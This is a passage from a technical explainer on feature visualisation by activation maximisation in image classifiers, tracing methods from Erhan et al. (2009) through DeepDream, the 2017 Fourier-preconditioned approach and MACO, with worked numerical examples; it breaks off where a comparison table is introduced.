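# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation, and how it relates to concept-based explanation

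## What activation maximisation shows, and the parts of a network it is applied to

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of the network, starts from an image (often random noise), and changes the pixels little by little to increase that part's output. The finished image is called a feature visualisation. Researchers interpret it as a picture of what that part detects, but this is an inference and can be wrong. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which score a picture against each class in a fixed list, such as "banana" or "school bus".

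### From pixels to class scores

These classifiers are mostly convolutional networks. According to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), this design dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. A different design, the transformer, has since taken over.

In a small example from the same slides, the input is an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A filter is a block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3, or 75 in total. At each patch of the image, the network multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it, then adds up the 75 products and a constant to get a single number. Sliding the filter across the whole image gives a 28 by 28 grid of these numbers, and six different filters give six grids.

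Each number in a grid is an activation, and the element that computes it is a unit, or neuron. The small layer therefore has 28 × 28 × 6 = 4,704 units. The grid for one filter is a channel, and all 784 units in a channel use the same weights. Stanford's written notes for an earlier run of the course, *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, justify this sharing by assuming that a feature useful at one position should also be useful at another. A channel is thus one detector applied across the whole image, which is why people in the field often say "neuron" or "filter" when they mean the whole channel.

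A function then sets negative activations to zero, and pooling layers shrink the grids. The next layer's filters slide over the six channels instead of the three colours, and this repeats up the network until the last layer gives one number per class, the class score. A final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Real networks are larger but have the same structure. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a classifier described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and it has 22 layers with weights. The first layer has 64 channels, each a grid of 112 by 112. Several middle layers have 512 channels of 14 by 14, and the last layer before the class scores has 1,024 channels of 7 by 7. The network averages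 each of those last grids to one number and computes 1,000 class scores from the 1,024 averages. As the grids get coarser, each unit depends on a larger part of the picture, and the patterns that activate it get more complex, from edges and blotches of colour near the input to honeycombs and wheels in later layers.

Channels can also be combined. Suppose that at one position the six channels of the small network give 0, 3, 0, 1, 0 and 0. These values are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis per channel. (Averaging each channel over its grid gives one such point for the whole image.) A direction is a vector in this space. A single channel is a direction along one axis, so the second channel is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), while (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)/√2 mixes the second and fourth channels equally. The response along a direction is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.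 The point above gives 3 on the second channel and (3 + 1)/√2, about 2.8, along the mixture. Another image, with activations 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and 0, gives only 2 on the second channel but about 3.5 along the mixture. Which image gives the stronger response therefore depends on the direction chosen.

### Following the gradient into the image

The Stanford notes describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Differentiable means that one can calculate how fast any number inside the network would change if some other number feeding into it rose slightly. Training uses this with the image held fixed: the algorithm calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation turns the arrangement round. The weights stay frozen, and the algorithm calculates how the chosen activation depends on each colour value of each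 pixel. That list of rates is the gradient with respect to the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write one step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ the activation to be raised, and $\epsilon$ a small step size. The loop stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps.

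The name comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who defined the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ is the frozen weights, and $\rho$ fixes the norm of the image, since otherwise raising the contrast would often be enough to increase the activation. A first-layer unit's activation, before any squashing function, is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the best image of a given norm is proportional to the weights, and activation maximisation returns the filter itself. Search becomes useful in deeper layers, where the weights apply to channels and can't be displayed as an image. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the best image there, because a deep unit's activation can have many separate peaks as a function of the image, and the search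 finds only one of them.

Almost any number that the network computes can serve as the target. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert list a unit at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, a class score, and a class probability. They used the channel for most of their images. In a GoogLeNet layer of 512 channels, each 14 by 14, the unit is one number, the channel is 196 numbers and the layer is about 100,000. A direction in activation space can also be a target, because the response along it is a number with a gradient.

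### From 2009 to DeepDream

The idea behind activation maximisation predates the networks it is now applied to. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. The obvious equivalent for an artificial network is to run a large collection of images through it and keep those that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that this leaves unclear how many images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image produced the activation. They avoided these problems by optimising an image from scratch.

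Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximisation on two kinds of network trained without labels, one set on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and the other on patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit they started from nine different random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation could have many peaks. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and recorded the other units in the layer, and found that the patterns mostly activated the unit they were made for. In the third layer, some patterns looked like pseudo-digits and others like corners. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked so well before because the data were simple.

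Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Labels made the target easy to choose, since each class has its own output unit. They maximised

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They chose the score over the probability because softmax makes classes compete: one can raise the probability of "goose" by lowering the scores of everything else. When they tried the probability, the images were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better images from scores, though they allow that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues point out a cost. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate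 "impala" strongly too, because the animals look alike, so a picture made from a raw score need not show what sets the class apart.

The technique reached a wide public in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), at Google, published the blog post *Inceptionism*. They first made class images from noise, and reported that these came out poorly without a constraint that neighbouring pixels be correlated, as they are in photographs. They then started from a photograph instead of noise, and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to instead of targeting a class. Low layers added strokes and ornament, while higher layers added whole objects. For example, a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became more like a bird with each pass. Two weeks later Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released the code, which let users supply a picture and pick the layers to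 enhance.

A DeepDream picture is weak evidence about any one unit because it mixes all the units of a layer. The starting photograph and the training data also affect the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and the network behind the cloud pictures had been trained mostly on images of animals. The posts did show that a network trained only to tell images apart holds much of the information needed to generate them.

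### Visualisation and attribution

Simonyan and colleagues also present a second technique, which uses the same derivative as their class images. They calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels of a particular photograph, but leave the photograph unchanged. For each pixel, they keep the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. The resulting saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

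Attribution identifies which parts of a given image were responsible for a given response, whereas feature visualisation shows what excites a part of the network in general. For the class "school bus", visualisation produces a synthetic image that represents the class, while attribution produces a different map for every photograph of a bus. Olah and colleagues warn that in older papers, some authors used "feature visualization" for what most now call attribution.

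Attribution is easier to check than activation maximisation. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects and entered a public competition, where 46.4 per cent of their answers were wrong even with five guesses per image. The winner's error rate was 29.9 per cent, but Simonyan's network had been trained without boxes. The class images had no comparable score, so readers could only judge them by eye.

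A cruder kind of attribution needs no gradient. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This was separate from their work on what activates individual channels.

### Starting from a concept

Activation maximisation starts with a part of the network and produces an image that the researcher must then name, whereas concept-based explanation starts with the name. The researcher chooses a recognisable idea, such as "striped", gathers images with and without it, and looks for a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. This direction, called a concept vector, usually spans many channels. Further methods, of which TCAV is the best known, test whether the score for a class such as "zebra" depends on that direction. In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote that they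 had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions for visualisation, and concept vectors offer a way to do so. However, the approach finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Because both approaches work in the same space, researchers can also run activation maximisation on a concept vector to see what image results.

### Three questions

Claims about what a unit or a direction "detects" run together three questions that need different evidence.

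- What excites it most? Activation maximisation is the direct way to find out, subject to the peak that the search happens to climb and to any constraint on the image.
- What does it respond to in ordinary images? Here one has to run real images through the network and look at weak and middling activations as well as the top few.
- What does the network's output depend on? For this somebody has to change something, by covering part of an image or shifting the activations along a direction, and measure what happens to the class score.

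Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation is useful because it separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. In the standard example, given by Nguyen and colleagues, a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, but one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch caused the activation. The argument is fair, but it concerns what activates the unit, not whether that activation affects the network's output.

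Maximising a class score, finding photographs that raise it and covering parts of a single photograph can give different results. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev and colleagues made images for the class "dumbbell", and the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but did not test this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bar with weights on its ends adds 5 to the "dumbbell" score and a gripping arm adds 1. Maximising the score then produces both a dumbbell and an arm. Suppose too that a barbell on a rack scores 4. In a collection of gym photographs, most of the images that raise the score might show barbells, although the optimised picture contains none. A photograph of a hand-held dumbbell scores 6, and suppose the runner-up class scores 4. Covering the arm lowers the "dumbbell"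 score to 5, so the label stays the same, but covering the weights lowers it to 1, so the label changes.

If the arm and the dumbbell each added 3 instead, the optimised picture could look the same. But covering the arm would cut the score from 6 to 3, and the network would no longer label the photograph "dumbbell".

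## How the 2017 method makes an image

Gradient ascent applied directly to the pixels of a deep network's input produces mostly noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert still repeatedly calculate a gradient and take a step, but they describe the image by numbers other than pixel values, and they shift, resize and rotate it slightly before each step.

### The number to maximise

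Let $A_{u,v,z}(x)$ be the activation at row $u$ and column $v$ of channel $z$ in the chosen layer when the input is image $x$, and let $s_k(x)$ be the score of class $k$. The five targets are then:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One position | $A_{u,v,z}(x)$ |
| Whole channel | $\sum_{u,v} A_{u,v,z}(x)$ |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{u,v,z} A_{u,v,z}(x)^2$ |
| Class score, before softmax | $s_k(x)$ |
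| Class probability | $p_k(x) = e^{s_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{s_j(x)}$ |

Some versions of the code average a channel instead of summing it, which makes the gradient smaller but does not move the objective's maxima. The square in the layer target has more effect, because the gradient of $A^2$ is $2A$ times the gradient of $A$. A unit with activation 3 therefore counts six times as much towards the next step as a unit with activation 0.5. This is why DeepDream exaggerates whatever a layer already responds to.

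The choice between the last two targets affects the quality of the image. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "goose" and "duck", and both score 2. The probability of "goose" is 0.5. If the search lowers the "duck" score to 0, the probability of "goose" rises to 0.88, although the image contains no more evidence of a goose than before. The gradient of the probability has a term for this:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k \left( \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x} \right)$$

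The sum inside the brackets lowers the scores of the rival classes. The factor $p_k$ in front could cause a separate problem, because with 1,000 classes it may be only about 0.001 at the start, which makes the gradient tiny. Maximising $\log p_k = s_k - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$ removes that factor but still lowers the rival classes' scores. Olah and colleagues tried this and found it no better than maximising the probability. That favours the explanation based on rival classes, although they report only their general experience, not measurements. They add that maximising the probability makes sense if a strong learned model of real images constrains the search.

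Scores also have a weakness. Adding the same amount $t$ to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a classifier altered this way, with a $t$ that depended strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. Attribution maps based on scores highlighted that corner for every image, while maps based on probabilities did not change. The experiment did not cover activation maximisation, but the same alteration would presumably distort an image made from a class score, since the search could raise the score by filling that corner.

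### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

The frequency of a pattern is how rapidly it changes across the image. A clear sky has low frequency, while a pattern that switches between light and dark at every pixel has the highest frequency an image can hold. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but plain gradient ascent gave Olah and colleagues images full of meaningless high-frequency patterns that the network responded to strongly. Carefully tuning the step size did not help. Longer runs also showed some of what the unit detects in real images, but the high-frequency patterns still dominated.

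*Feature Visualization* (2017) tentatively attributes the noise to strided convolutions and pooling, but does not claim to explain it fully. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between one position and the next. In a row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two positions, but pixel 4 falls under only one. If all the weights are equal, pixels 3 and 5 therefore receive twice the gradient of pixel 4. In two dimensions the ratio can reach four to one, as *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows for the equivalent operation in networks that generate images.

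A pattern can arise even when the filter positions do not overlap. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 16 by 16 pixel image and a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, again with a stride of 2. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so one pixel in every block of four receives a gradient of −1 and the others receive 1. Some networks also contain single-pixel filters with a stride of 2. These filters pass gradient to only one position in four (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

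Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, so during backpropagation only that activation's position receives any gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the share of high frequencies in the gradient of ResNet50, a widely used network, jumped at each max-pooling layer. The same happened in an untrained copy, so at least part of the noise comes from the architecture rather than training. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole window, the gradients contained less high-frequency power. They were trying to improve attribution maps and did not make visualisations, but activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient at every step.

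The noise is also closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, note that gradient ascent can produce both. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the main difference is that an adversarial attack starts from a particular picture, whereas feature visualisation can start from random noise.

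Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large combined effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. If the gradient for each number has a size of 0.001, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 1.5, although no single change would be visible. The noise therefore correctly shows what excites the unit most, but it is a poor guide to what the unit responds to in ordinary images, which hardly ever contain such patterns.

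### Penalties on fine detail

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the target for differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual penalty is total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use a version with an adjustable exponent $\beta$. Leaving out constants, it is, for each colour,

$$\sum_{u,v} \left( (x_{u,v+1} - x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u+1,v} - x_{u,v})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

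The exponent $\beta$ affects whether the image has isolated spikes or blur. Suppose a row of pixels brightens from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 whether the change happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1, so it does not discourage sharp changes as such. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 in total for the ten steps, which pushes the search towards gradual changes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a spoonbill from a network's activations, the picture contained isolated spikes with $\beta = 1$. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the picture blurrier.

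Blurring the image a little at each step has a similar effect. It weakens higher frequencies more, so it is equivalent to a penalty that grows with frequency. Olah and colleagues point out that both methods suppress the high frequencies in the edges of real objects along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, helps slightly.

The standard settings in *Feature Visualization* do not include such a penalty, but other researchers still use one. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise learned directions in activation space.

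### Small random transformations

The second remedy is to look for an image that still activates the unit after a small shift, rotation or change of size. Olah and colleagues call this transformation robustness. If $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation and $a$ the activation to be raised, the search maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a(\tau(x)) \right]$$

The program approximates this average by picking one random transformation at each step, applying it to the image, and following the gradient for the result. Over many steps, the choices average out.

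Shifting the image between steps, called jitter, helps cancel noise. Suppose that the gradient along a row of pixels alternates +1, −1, +1, −1 because of a layer's stride. The stride's grid is fixed to the network's input, so if the program moves the image by one pixel, the same image pixels now receive −1, +1, −1, +1, and the two steps cancel. But a patch of colour twenty pixels wide lies in almost the same place after the shift, so its gradients add up.

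Odena and colleagues compared DeepDream pictures made with and without jitter. The checkerboard patterns were severe when the network always saw the image in the same position, and changing the position at every step reduced them. Mahendran and Vedaldi used jitter when they maximised the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, and got larger and crisper structures. Jitter therefore avoids the blur that a strong penalty causes.

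An image that has to activate a unit under many transformations generally can't reach as high an activation as one that has to work in a single position. The search also favours patterns that tolerate the transformations, so if a unit depends on detail one or two pixels wide, or on an exact angle, the image will tend to understate this. A researcher who chooses the range of shifts and rotations is therefore making an assumption about which changes shouldn't affect the unit.

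### Changing the coordinates of the image

The third technique, which mathematicians call preconditioning, changes the steps the program takes. The program can describe the image by numbers other than its pixel values and follow the gradient with respect to those numbers. The optimisation then takes a different route, though the target image may be the same.

An image of just two pixels is enough to show how it works. Let $m$ be the mean of the two pixels and $d$ half the gap between them, so that

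$$x_1 = m + d, \qquad x_2 = m - d$$

The mean is the low-frequency part of this tiny image, and the difference $d$ is the high-frequency part. Suppose the gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, −0.8), so the activation rises if the first pixel gets lighter or the second gets darker. A plain step of size 1 adds 1 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.8 from the second. The mean changes by 0.1 and the difference by 0.9, so the step almost entirely changes the contrast between the two pixels.

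Now replace $d$ by a scaled coordinate $w$, with $d = 0.1w$:

$$x_1 = m + 0.1w, \qquad x_2 = m - 0.1w$$

The gradient with respect to $m$ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. A step of size 1 raises the mean by 0.2 and $w$ by 0.18, but the change in $w$ adds only 0.018 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.018 from the second. This is because the scale of 0.1 applies twice, once in the gradient and again in the conversion back to pixels. The pixels change by 0.218 and 0.182, so both get lighter, even though darkening the second pixel would raise the activation. The activation still rises, by about 0.218 − 0.8 × 0.182 ≈ 0.07 if the step is small enough for the gradient to remain accurate.

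The same holds for images of any size. If the pixels are $x = Mz$ for some matrix $M$ and the program takes steps in $z$, then a gradient $g$ with respect to the pixels changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon \, M M^{\top} g$$

As long as $M$ can be reversed, every image remains reachable and every peak of the activation stays where it was. A penalty, by contrast, moves the peaks. If the gradient in the example stayed at (1, −0.8), the difference would grow by 0.018 at every step and reach 0.9 after fifty. If one instead subtracted a penalty of $9d^2$ from the activation, the difference would stop growing at 0.1. Olah and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their method resists high frequencies but lets them form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

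For a whole image, the Fourier transform takes the place of the mean and difference. It represents the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, each with a coefficient that gives its strength and position. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, to about the same degree everywhere in the picture, so the coefficients of different waves are uncorrelated. Low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones, so Olah and colleagues scale the coefficients to give every frequency equal energy.

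The scaling matters more than the transform. In the two-pixel example, steps in $m$ and the unscaled $d$ would change the mean by 0.2 and the difference by 1.8, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier representation itself with suppressing noise, but their printed algorithm does not scale by frequency. With the plain gradient steps it specifies, the transform alone would not change the direction of each step. The random transformations in the same algorithm are a more likely reason for the cleaner images.

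The exact scaling appears in the published code. Olah and colleagues released theirs as a library called Lucid, and ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted parts of it in a single script. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, that version multiplies the coefficient of a wave with frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, by

$$\frac{\sqrt{WH}}{\max\left(f, \; 1/\max(W,H)\right)}$$

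The lower limit on $f$ prevents division by zero for the constant part of the image. At 128 by 128 pixels, a wave that crosses the image once has a frequency of 1/128, and a wave that alternates at every pixel has a frequency of 1/2, so the scale for the slow wave is 64 times the scale for the fast one.

Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured the correlations in the training images and derived a matrix from them. In ryanholbrook's version, the program calculates the three colour values from three uncorrelated coordinates $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. With the weights rounded to two decimal places, the formulas are

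$$\begin{aligned} R &= 0.56\,c_1 + 0.19\,c_2 + 0.04\,c_3 \\ G &= 0.58\,c_1 - 0.11\,c_3 \\ B &= 0.58\,c_1 - 0.19\,c_2 + 0.06\,c_3 \end{aligned}$$

The first coordinate raises all three colours almost equally, so it controls brightness. The second moves red and blue in opposite directions, and the third moves green in the opposite direction to red and blue. A one-unit change in the second coordinate moves the colour about 28 per cent as far as the same change in the first, and a one-unit change in the third moves it about 13 per cent as far. The search can therefore change brightness quickly, but it produces strong colours only under a persistent gradient.

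Finally, the program passes each colour value through the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, whose output lies between 0 and 1. This keeps every pixel within the range that a screen can display. It also stops the values from growing without limit, as the fixed norm did in the 2009 method.

### The published settings

Olah and colleagues made their images with 2,560 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05, unless they note otherwise. The procedure is as follows, with the transformations in their published order.

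1. Fill the Fourier coefficients with small random numbers. Lucent, a version of the library for the PyTorch framework, uses a standard deviation of 0.01 by default.
2. Scale the coefficients by frequency, reverse the Fourier transform, mix the colours and apply the sigmoid. The result is the current image.
3. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges.
4. Shift it by a random amount of up to 16 pixels.
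5. Resize it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
6. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
7. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
8. Crop the padding.
9. Run the network on the result, calculate the gradient of the target with respect to the Fourier coefficients, and let Adam change them.
10. Return to the second step, and after 2,560 rounds keep the untransformed image.

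Unlike plain gradient ascent, Adam keeps a running record of the size of each coordinate's gradient and divides that coordinate's step by it, so coordinates with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. Its first step moves every coordinate by roughly the learning rate, in whichever direction raises the target. Applied to the pixels of the two-pixel image, it would add 0.05 to one and take 0.05 from the other, changing their difference but not their mean. In the scaled coordinates, it would raise the mean by 0.05 and the difference by 0.005. The scaling still favours the mean by ten to one, though it counts only once.

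The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the length of a step. If the length is the largest change to any single pixel, the best step changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, much as Adam's first step does. Olah and colleagues compare measures of distance and observe that this one increases high frequencies, while measuring distance in the decorrelated coordinates reduces them.

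### Several images for one target

Each search yields one image, but a channel may respond to several kinds of pattern. Earlier researchers used real photographs to address this. According to *Feature Visualization*, Wei and colleagues clustered the activations of the training images and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Another group started the search from a varied set of photographs, with limited success.

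Olah and colleagues instead optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. To compare two images they use a Gram matrix, an idea from programs that copy the style of a painting. For one image, the entry for channels $i$ and $j$ of a layer is

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{u,v} A_{u,v,i} \, A_{u,v,j}$$

The entry is large if the two channels are active at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where in the image they occur. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

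$$C_{\text{diversity}} = - \sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

Here $\operatorname{vec}$ turns a matrix into a list of its entries. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. The program maximises this term together with the ordinary target for each image.

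Suppose a layer has two channels, and in the first image only channel 1 is active, at a single position, with an activation of 1. Its Gram matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If a second image contains the same pattern in a different place, its matrix is the same and the similarity is 1, so the search cannot reduce the similarity just by moving a pattern. If the second image instead activates both channels at the same position, each with an activation of 1, all four entries of its matrix are 1 and the similarity falls to 0.5. If it activates only channel 2, the similarity is 0.

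The resulting images can reveal that a channel responds to more than one kind of object, but they need careful interpretation. Olah and colleagues found that the term that makes the images differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. It can also divide the range of things a channel responds to in unnatural ways. For a channel that responds to balls, one might want separate images of a football and a tennis ball, but the term does not favour that division over any other. They write that the term can take many forms and that they do not yet understand the benefits of each very well.

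### Whether the new coordinates change the result

Olah and colleagues thought the images made in the decorrelated coordinates looked much better and took shape faster, but they caution that a fair comparison is hard because each method needs its own settings. They were also unsure why the results differed. The new coordinates might only speed up the search, so that plain gradient ascent would reach the same image given enough time, or they might lead to a different local maximum.

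"Feature Visualization" reports mixed evidence on whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also change which image it finds. Plain gradient ascent seemed to keep improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it was slow rather than stuck on a worse peak. But with every other constraint switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that they also affect which image the search finds.

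The second possibility can hold even though the peaks stay in place. Each peak has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search climbs to it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, a later article on ways of representing images for optimisation, states that changing coordinates is known to change the sizes of these basins and so the likely result. Suppose that, in the two-pixel example, the activation has one peak where both pixels are light and another where one is light and the other dark. From a grey start with the gradient (1, −0.8), a plain step heads towards the second peak, while a step in the scaled coordinates heads towards the first.

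The evidence from 2017 cannot separate these explanations, because an unfinished search looks much the same in either case. The image may lack high frequencies because the search has moved towards a smoother peak, or because it has not yet built them up. To tell them apart, one could start both searches from the same image, without random transformations, and run them until the activation stopped rising. If both arrived at the same image, the coordinates would have affected only the speed. If they arrived at different images with similar activations, the coordinates would have determined which of the unit's preferred patterns the researcher saw.

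## Stronger image priors and what they add to the picture

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described a trade-off that still applies to later methods. If the image prior is weak, the search can produce images unlike anything the network receives in use. Strengthening the prior makes the images look realistic, but some of their content may then come from the prior rather than the unit.

The "bell pepper" class of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, illustrates the problem. Nguyen and colleagues note that images made with simple priors, such as blurring, often contained scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which might be enough to tell peppers from the other 999 classes, or it may have learned the whole shape and the search failed to assemble it. A prior that favours whole objects would tend to produce a whole pepper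 in either case.

### Searching inside an image generator

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a method that all three of them had published with two other researchers in 2016. The five took the part of CaffeNet that converts an image $x$ into 4,096 numbers, $E(x)$, and trained a second network, a generator $G$, to convert the numbers back, so that $G(E(x)) \approx x$. The training also rewarded images that looked real. To visualise a unit, they froze both networks and searched for a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, instead of an image:

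$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - R(h)$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation and $R$ is a small penalty on large values in $h$. A step in $h$ changes many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs on which CaffeNet was also trained. The colours and overall structure looked more natural than in earlier work, though Nguyen and colleagues call this a subjective judgement. The images varied little and resembled the nine real photographs that activated the unit most.

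The same survey gives a formula that shows where the content of such an image comes from. If $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the prior and $p(y \mid x)$ the classifier's probability for the chosen class, each step changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \text{noise}$$

Only the first term depends on the classifier. The second adds whatever makes the image more probable, even if the classifier ignores it. In the dumbbell example, suppose the search maximises the sum of the activation and $\log p(x)$, with invented numbers. A dumbbell gives an activation of 5, and an arm adds nothing to it. If $\log p(x)$ is −10 for a dumbbell with an arm and −12 for a dumbbell alone, the sums are −5 and −7, so the optimised image contains an arm. The arm would still appear if it lowered the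 activation by 1, because the sum would then be −6.

### Fixing the strength of each frequency

Because of this problem, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) avoided learned generators in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Their method, MACO, takes only one statistic from real images.

Fel and colleagues needed a new method because the 2017 one failed on recent networks. They used its coordinates to make images for all 1,000 classes of ViT, a transformer that divides a picture into square patches, and found that the images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG. The scaling in the 2017 coordinates only slows the growth of high frequencies, and Fel and colleagues suggest that it is too weak for very deep models. They also report that more random transformations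 did not help. But ViT differs from VGG in its overall design, so the comparison does not prove that depth is the cause.

MACO sets a hard limit. It fixes the strengths of the waves, or magnitudes $r$, at their average over ImageNet photographs, and the search changes only the positions of their crests, or phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ a\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right) \right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} |\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

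Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of photographs and $\tau$ a random transformation. Suppose a row of pixels consists of three waves with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the last being the finest. The search can slide each wave sideways, which changes its phase, but it can't change the wave's strength, or magnitude. If all three crests meet at one pixel, they add up to 7 there and form a bright spot. The finest wave stays at strength 1, however strongly the unit responds to it. Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with psychophysical experiments in which people were more sensitive to phase than to magnitude.

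MACO uses two transformations, a little random noise and a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues compared it with the 2017 method on ViT, FlexiViT (a related transformer) and ResNet50V2, using 500 class images per network. One score measured how far each image lay from real photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. On ViT, this distance was 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the 2017 method. Other classifiers also recognised the MACO images more often. VGG16 identified 90 per cent of those made from ResNet50V2, against 20 per cent for the 2017 method. Recognition by other classifiers shows that an image contains features of the class that several networks share, but they would also recognise a stock picture of the class.

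In their most informative experiment, they removed parts of the method one at a time on FlexiViT. The FID column in the table compares a set of images with a set of real photographs. Lower values of both FID and distance mean the images are closer to real ones.

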